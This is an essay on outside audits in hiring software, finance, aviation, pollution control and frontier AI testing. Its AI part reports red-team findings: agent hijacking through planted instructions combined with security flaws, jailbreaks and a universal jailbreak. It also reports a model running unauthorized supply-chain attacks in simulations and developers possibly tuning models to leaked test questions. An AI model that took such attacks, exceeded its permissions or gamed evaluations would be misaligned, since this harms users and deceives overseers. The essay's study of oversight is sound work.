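The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants to an interview. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 40 percent divided by 60 percent, or 0.67. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, because a tool can advance women and Black applicants at fairly high rates overall while rejecting most Black women.

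In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may have a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages one group whether or not the employer intends it. This "four-fifths rule" is a rough guide for deciding what to investigate. In the example, the tool would have to advance 48 Black applicants to reach 0.8.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the cutoff to the employer. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are 18 men and 2 women, and the employer interviews only those 20, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

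The required calculations also leave out age and disability, so a New York bias audit would not have to measure bias against older applicants. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected such applicants.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark, at 0.8 or any other ratio. The rules from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) include a worked example in which an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could post that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the DCWP's guide for employers,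 confirms that this law doesn't require them to act on a poor result.

Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them. The DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission. A bias audit is therefore closer to an evaluation than to an audit, because the auditor reports a number without judging whether the tool has passed.

### What 155 students could find

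In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined what the law had made public a few months after enforcement began. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of leading internship providers and companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether anything had been missed, which turned up two more audits.

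| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The share may be lower among New York employers generally, because the list included companies the researchers already knew had published audits. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

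A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the definition doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have kept its audit private, or posted it where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. Outsiders can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and concluded that nobody could calculate a rate of noncompliance. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

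One of the others had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. The law therefore had some effect, but a researcher counting posted audits would have missed it.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several also said they had clients who paid for a legally required audit and then refused to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

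Employers have a financial reason to hide poor results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC bring a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation per day, and the employer pays it only if the city finds out. The duty to publish therefore puts the most pressure on the employers whose tools most need fixing, but also gives them the strongest reason to disobey.

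### The Comptroller's review

The risk of getting caught was small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

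The low number did not mean employers were complying. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article for a consulting firm that sells bias audits.

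The DCWP had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, in a set of audits in which the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for such checks or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

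The city has not confirmed the 17 potential violations. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful employers. A review of published audits also misses companies that published none.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, and check whether companies renewed their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified.

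### Why so few employers responded

CDT emphasizes the problem of the law's narrow definition. A bank that gives a software score the same weight as an interview need not publish anything, even under stricter enforcement. The Council wrote only that a tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The DCWP added the three conditions that give the phrase its narrow meaning, so it could probably broaden them without a new law. The number of employers the definition exempts is unknown, because the 23 that told Wright and colleagues the law did not apply to them may have included some with no hiring software.

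Even under a broader definition, each employer would still decide in private whether the law applied to it. The employer doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. Outsiders can't see how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score. One employer in the study posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The city could reduce this problem by making every employer that uses hiring software file a short statement of how it uses the software and why it considers itself exempt, if it does.

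Enforcement that depends on complaints fails partly because of this secrecy. Applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software rejected them, so they don't know to complain. But enforcement is also poor for employers that accept that the law covers them. The Comptroller's staff found possible violations in audits that the city had already checked. Of the explanations, poor enforcement has the strongest evidence and would be the easiest for the city to act on.

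Sources disagree about how far the DCWP may go without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's review found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The department's check of 32 companies shows that it can at least read what employers publish.

Solving all three problems would produce more and better audits, but an employer with a ratio of 0.33 could still keep its tool. The law depends on applicants avoiding such employers, and on employers wanting to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Applicants can't avoid a biased tool if they can't find the audit, and the students often failed to find one after clicking through more than 15 pages. Of Bogen's complements, the city has a standard way to measure bias and a partial channel for reporting it, but it doesn't require anyone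 to fix it. The law also places responsibility on the employer, which usually can't repair the vendor's software and can only stop using it or demand a better version.

### Disclosure as a first step

The city had reasons to begin with disclosure. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then the DCWP's commissioner, told the Council that a bias audit had been "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept." She said her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach". Setting a pass mark in 2021 could have committed the city to a poor measure before anyone had tried it. Disclosure created a market for auditors, gave them a common method, and provided the public with its first figures. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as a first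 in the nation, from a time when cities and states had to act without comprehensive national legislation.

While the DCWP was writing the rules, Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union told it that the law "falls far short of providing comprehensive protections". The argument that the law is a first step has weakened, because New York has not added a pass mark or a duty to fix biased tools in the five years since the law passed.

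Connecticut and Illinois have passed laws regulating AI tools in employment decisions, but neither requires a bias audit. Connecticut based parts of its new law on Local Law 144 but left out the audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). From October 2027, employers there must give notice when they use such tools, and courts may consider evidence of testing for bias in discrimination cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. Local Law 144 requires an audit but doesn't prohibit employers from using a tool that does poorly on it.

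Enforcement in New York may become stricter. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, became the DCWP's commissioner in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Levine's early work has also covered pricing and subscriptions, and it is unclear whether the new approach has led to any penalties under Local Law 144.

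The Council has moved more slowly. *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the DCWP, which would take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties.

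## Outside checks in finance, aviation and factory pollution

New York lets employers choose and pay the auditors who check their hiring software. Public companies have long hired their financial auditors on similar terms. Bogen pointed to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation, but Rubio-Licht's article gives no examples. The best documented are the collapse of the energy company Enron and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Unlike either case, a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of changing the rules for some auditors, chosen at random.

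### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron from the mid-1980s. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

Enron kept debts and losses off its books by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate companies. The accounting rules of the time allowed this if an outside investor controlled the partnership and supplied at least 3 percent of its capital. An Enron employee managed one partnership, Chewco, and Enron had backed part of the supposedly outside money. Chewco therefore did not meet these conditions, and its debts belonged on Enron's balance sheet. Andersen later told Congress that Enron had withheld information about Chewco.

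Andersen also let some errors it had found go uncorrected. In the audit for 1997, it proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's reported profit of $105 million by $51 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway because it judged the amount immaterial. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client and decided to keep it. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after complaints from Enron, Andersen removed an in-house accounting expert from Enron matters. The expert had objected to some of Enron's methods.

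Enron restated its accounts in November 2001, erasing nearly $600 million of past profit. The restatement included the corrections that Andersen had proposed for 1997. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Andersen employees had destroyed Enron documents that autumn, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

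Andersen had leverage over Enron that AI testers lack, so Bogen's point that outside testers cannot make a company fix a problem does not quite fit this case. A public company in the United States needs a clean audit opinion to file acceptable accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Andersen could have refused to sign until Enron made the corrections, but that would have put its fees at risk. Enron supplied less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, though it mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account. A testing firm whose only clients were three AI developers would have much more to lose by offending one of them.

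### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC. Audit firms had previously reviewed one another. The PCAOB now registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or expel them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

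The act also banned auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. They may still sell others, such as tax advice, if a committee of the client's independent directors approves. That committee, not the managers, now hires the auditor and sets its fee. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and willfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison.

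Audit firms have a reason to fix their own weaknesses too. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't addressed them by then. This is close to what Bogen wants, because the consequence of a finding is settled before the inspection begins.

However, the company still pays for its own audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen testified for a rule forcing companies to change auditors periodically, and that Congress left it out of the law. The ban on consulting would have removed about half of Andersen's income from Enron, but an auditor with a $25 million audit fee at stake still has a strong reason to keep its client happy.

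Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, offer some evidence that it matters who pays for a check. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake with the company being rated.

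### Whether inspections improved audits

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, which means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. In August 2026 the board published results for the six largest firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, compared them with earlier years:

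| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell gradually during the 2010s, according to *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, a post on the accounting trade blog Going Concern. It then rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Other parts of the market do much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined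 in 2025, down from more than 75 percent a year earlier.

These rates don't show how good the average audit is, because inspectors select most audits based on risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a group that represents the audit profession, likewise cautions that inspection findings are not a full assessment of a firm. A falling rate can mean that auditors have become more careful or that inspectors have become more lenient.

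George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, suspects the inspections were lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been 14 to 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued. The odds of a drop as large as EY's happening by chance were about 1 in 6,000. EY attributes its drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB, which had published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, did not explain this one.

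Kramer also noticed that the four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, with EY's last, whereas all four had the same date the year before. An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft of its report before the board, and it can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation for the dates is that the board removed some of its inspectors' findings after firms objected, but concedes that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. The smaller firms' rates also fell sharply, which could reflect better audits or softer inspections across the industry.

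A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the inspectors' counts. Some countries had refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more willing to report problems.

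Auditors have also cheated on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG officials obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff revised the paperwork for some of them. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Similarly, an AI developer that learned which test questions an outside evaluator planned to use could prepare its model for them.

### The oversight board in 2026

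In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB completed 28 cases over audit work in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner, became chairman in February 2026.

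In June the new board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. One law firm told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

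The PCAOB is continuing to operate, though. In November it approved a strategy through 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is down from about $400 million in 2025. The PCAOB also set up five specialist enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

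New appointments and smaller budgets brought all of this about without Congress amending the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The people in charge of an AI law could likewise stop enforcing it without any change to the duties it places on developers and auditors.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can fly it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with FAA staff. Under a system it adopted in 2005, it authorizes a whole company, which then selects and manages the employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

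The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it pointing too high. During test flights in 2016, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need. Airline pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

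In October 2018, a bad sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing already had evidence of the danger in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to MCAS switching on unexpectedly in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Safety assessments typically assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In an internal 2016 survey, 39 percent of employees in that role said they had perceived undue pressure.

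The FAA failed in a different way after the first crash. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft, but it had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let flights continue while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Before the aircraft was allowed to fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they detected the problem.

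The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but under tighter rules. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work. The act protects these employees' communication with the agency and penalizes managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without the pilot's input. Before the FAA delegates work on new or unusual critical features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

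The act also ordered an outside review of safety culture at manufacturers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against the FAA's representatives, because managers could still influence matters such as their salaries.

The people checking the aircraft worked for its manufacturer, so the case cannot show how well third-party assessors would have done. It does show how little access achieves without independence, since Boeing's representatives could see far more than an outside tester and the crucial test result still did not reach the FAA. Evaluators placed inside an AI company would have a different employer, but they would also depend on its staff to tell them where to look. Bogen's list omits the possibility that a regulator has a finding, a clear responsibility and the power to order a fix but still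 decides to wait, as the FAA did after the first crash.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and files a report with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the court's safeguards, the regulator must recertify auditors every two years, an audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certification.

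But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, although a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another system. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this type of audit. They randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

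1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

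Late in the second year, the engineers also made repeat checks at plants under the old rules, where the auditors had not expected any. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors there had reported only 7 percent of readings above the legal limit. The engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors favored figures slightly under the limit, which made a plant look legal without inviting suspicion:

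| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | In auditors' reports | In repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new rules reduced this to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came mainly from different incentives rather than better auditors.

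About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contributed to it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

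The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to work best together. Higher pay without repeat checks, for example, would have let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. They also warned that the results might fade after two years if the engineers doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

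### Why the regulator's penalties mattered

A more honest report affects a plant only if someone acts on it. The Gujarat regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, and it used these powers. In the year before the experiment, about 10 percent of the plants in the study lost a utility connection at least once.

The regulator used its harshest measures mainly against the worst offenders. Closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10 percent of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Pollution likewise fell mainly at the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit changed little, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

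Duflo and colleagues did not vary the penalties, so the experiment does not prove that the plants were responding to them, but it's hard to explain otherwise why the improvement was concentrated where punishment was most likely. The result supports Bogen's view that audit findings need consequences. It also shows that enforcement depends on honest reporting, because the regulator could already impose these penalties under the old rules, but false reports had made the audits useless for that purpose. The extra cost was about $1,300 per plant, against benefits that the researchers tentatively put at $7,300.

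### Applying the lessons to AI

Central payment is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. AI developers could pay into a fund that hires their assessors, much as public companies pay fees that finance the PCAOB. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor.

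Random assignment is harder with only a few developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take the same measurements at similar plants. An assessor of frontier models may need months to learn how one developer's systems work, and would lose much of that knowledge by moving every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. A regulator could assign an assessor to a developer for perhaps three years, and the developer still couldn't replace the assessor after a bad report. But with so few developers, a regulator could check every important assessment instead of one in five.

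Repeat checks depend on agreement about what to measure. In Gujarat the auditors and engineers tested the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment. AI evaluations often lack common methods. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online essay, says people cite results side by side even though inconsistent methods make them hard to compare. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, adds that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance.

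Chance is the easiest of these problems to solve. In the invented hospital test, suppose two firms each make 200 attempts and the model's true compliance rate is 12 percent. Even if both firms did everything correctly, their results would differ by 6.5 percentage points or more about one time in 20. With 2,000 attempts each, the equivalent gap would be about 2 points. A regulator could also require both firms to use the same version and settings. More attempts won't settle what counts as working code, so a bonus for matching the repeat check would reward the firm that guessed the checker's definition.

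Financial auditing suggests how AI audits could proceed while measurements remain unsettled. Financial accounts also contain judgments, such as how much a patent is worth, and PCAOB inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors of AI assessments could check whether an assessor had adequate access, tried hard enough to defeat the safeguards and reported its failures. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, also draw on finance to argue for mandatory audits by professionals under government oversight. Google DeepMind's chief executive has proposed an industry standards body modeled on a different financial regulator.

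Inspectors would still need standards, and those could go out of date quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A pollution limit can stay useful for decades, but inspectors may learn nothing about a new model from a test that its predecessor passed easily.

Even a well-designed audit system needs a way to make companies take part. If a plant failed to submit an audit, Gujarat's regulator could close it and cut off its water and electricity. About 30 percent of the plants in the experiment still submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or said the rules did not cover them, but others apparently preferred to risk the penalty.

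## How AI companies responded to outside findings, 2023 to 2026

The organizations that test frontier models are rarely backed by anyone with the power of Gujarat's regulator, which could close a factory after a bad audit. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler counted how often developers publicly responded to outside testers' findings. Of 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, 154 (86 percent) had no adequate response on record. This is the broadest evidence so far on Bogen's claim, but it measures what developers announced, which may differ from what they did.

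### How the study counted responses

Casper and colleagues identified 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, or about 2.5 each.

To count as adverse, a finding had to rest on empirical results and concern an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe a potentially credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, their published statements of how they will assess and limit severe risks. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance. For each finding that met these criteria, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company. This meant a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly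 documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse | 211 | 19% |
| Met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| No specific and proportionate public response | 154 | 86% |

In the invented hospital test, the firm reports that a named model wrote working attack code 12 percent of the time. This finding would probably count as adverse, because most safety frameworks cover cyberattacks. The researchers would record a response if the developer added a filter and credited the testing firm, but not if it only replied that it takes security seriously, or added the filter without telling anyone.

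The 86 percent is a share of serious findings, not of all outside findings or of companies. The 909 findings that did not count as adverse were not all good news. An alarming result about an unnamed model would be among them. So would most evidence of discrimination, because safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

Safety frameworks are a fair standard in one respect, because outsiders who use them are applying the developer's own definition of danger. But the definitions are often vague, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a result counts as a hazard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks against a detailed list of criteria, and the median score was 18 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, likewise described the frameworks as having "weak teeth".

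Casper and colleagues also documented policymakers making some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent. Information about dangerous models therefore reached some governments, which is part of what Bogen wants from a reporting channel, but only one of the 40 cases involved binding action.

### A fix within one business day

The best-documented response began in July 2025, when OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker.

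They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the AI agent will read. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI immediately reported the attack to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

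This case meets every part of the study's definition because OpenAI publicly described a specific fix and credited CAISI with the discovery. Nearly everything favored a fix. The attack clearly worked, so there was little to dispute. CAISI could contact the responsible engineers directly, and the repair evidently took little time. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to protect users' accounts, so no law was needed to make it act. Many findings about frontier models are harder to deal with. If a model can provide too much information about dangerous viruses, for example, its developer may have to retrain it, restrict who can use it or delay its release.

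OpenAI published its account on September 12. Until then, anyone counting public responses would have recorded none.

### Results without names

In May 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), published its first test results, which covered five leading models. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute referred to the models by color and did not reveal their developers.

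No traceable response followed, and the anonymous format made one unlikely. Customers could not ask the developer of the purple model what it had changed, and journalists could not retest the model six months later. A developer's reputation would have been the same whether it repaired its safeguards that week or did nothing. Developers gave access voluntarily and may have required anonymity in return. The study counted only identifiable models and developers, so neither its 154 unanswered findings nor the 86 percent figure includes these adverse results.

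The UK AI Security Institute now names models in some of its reports. On September 28, 2026, after the study's cutoff, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such an attack compromises software that other programs or organizations rely on. Because the institute named the model and compared it with its predecessors, outsiders can repeat the test on OpenAI's next model and see whether the attacks have become rarer.

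### Fixes that nobody announced

Developers do fix problems without publishing a separate account of each one. Between May and August 2025, AISI tested the safeguards OpenAI had designed to prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI probed prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, it fixed problems in the products, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained the software that detects misuse. The company described this work in a few paragraphs, which did not give outsiders enough detail to match most of the reports to particular fixes.

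Anthropic had a similar arrangement with the US and UK governments. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company wrote that it had patched several weaknesses in its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for attempts at misuse. The discovery of a universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests, led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

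The US government supported both accounts. NIST, which houses CAISI, credited the center's work with "concrete security improvements" in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Developers' own research could explain much of that gain, and the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

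These cases prove that fixes happen out of public view, but they don't show how many of the 154 findings developers fixed that way. The vulnerabilities that AISI sent privately to OpenAI may never have appeared as separate findings in a published report, in which case the study did not include them. Government testers also had weekly or daily contact with the developers' engineers, while an academic who posts a paper about a model may have no contact with its developer. A high rate of fixes for government testers' findings is therefore weak evidence that developers fix what academics find.

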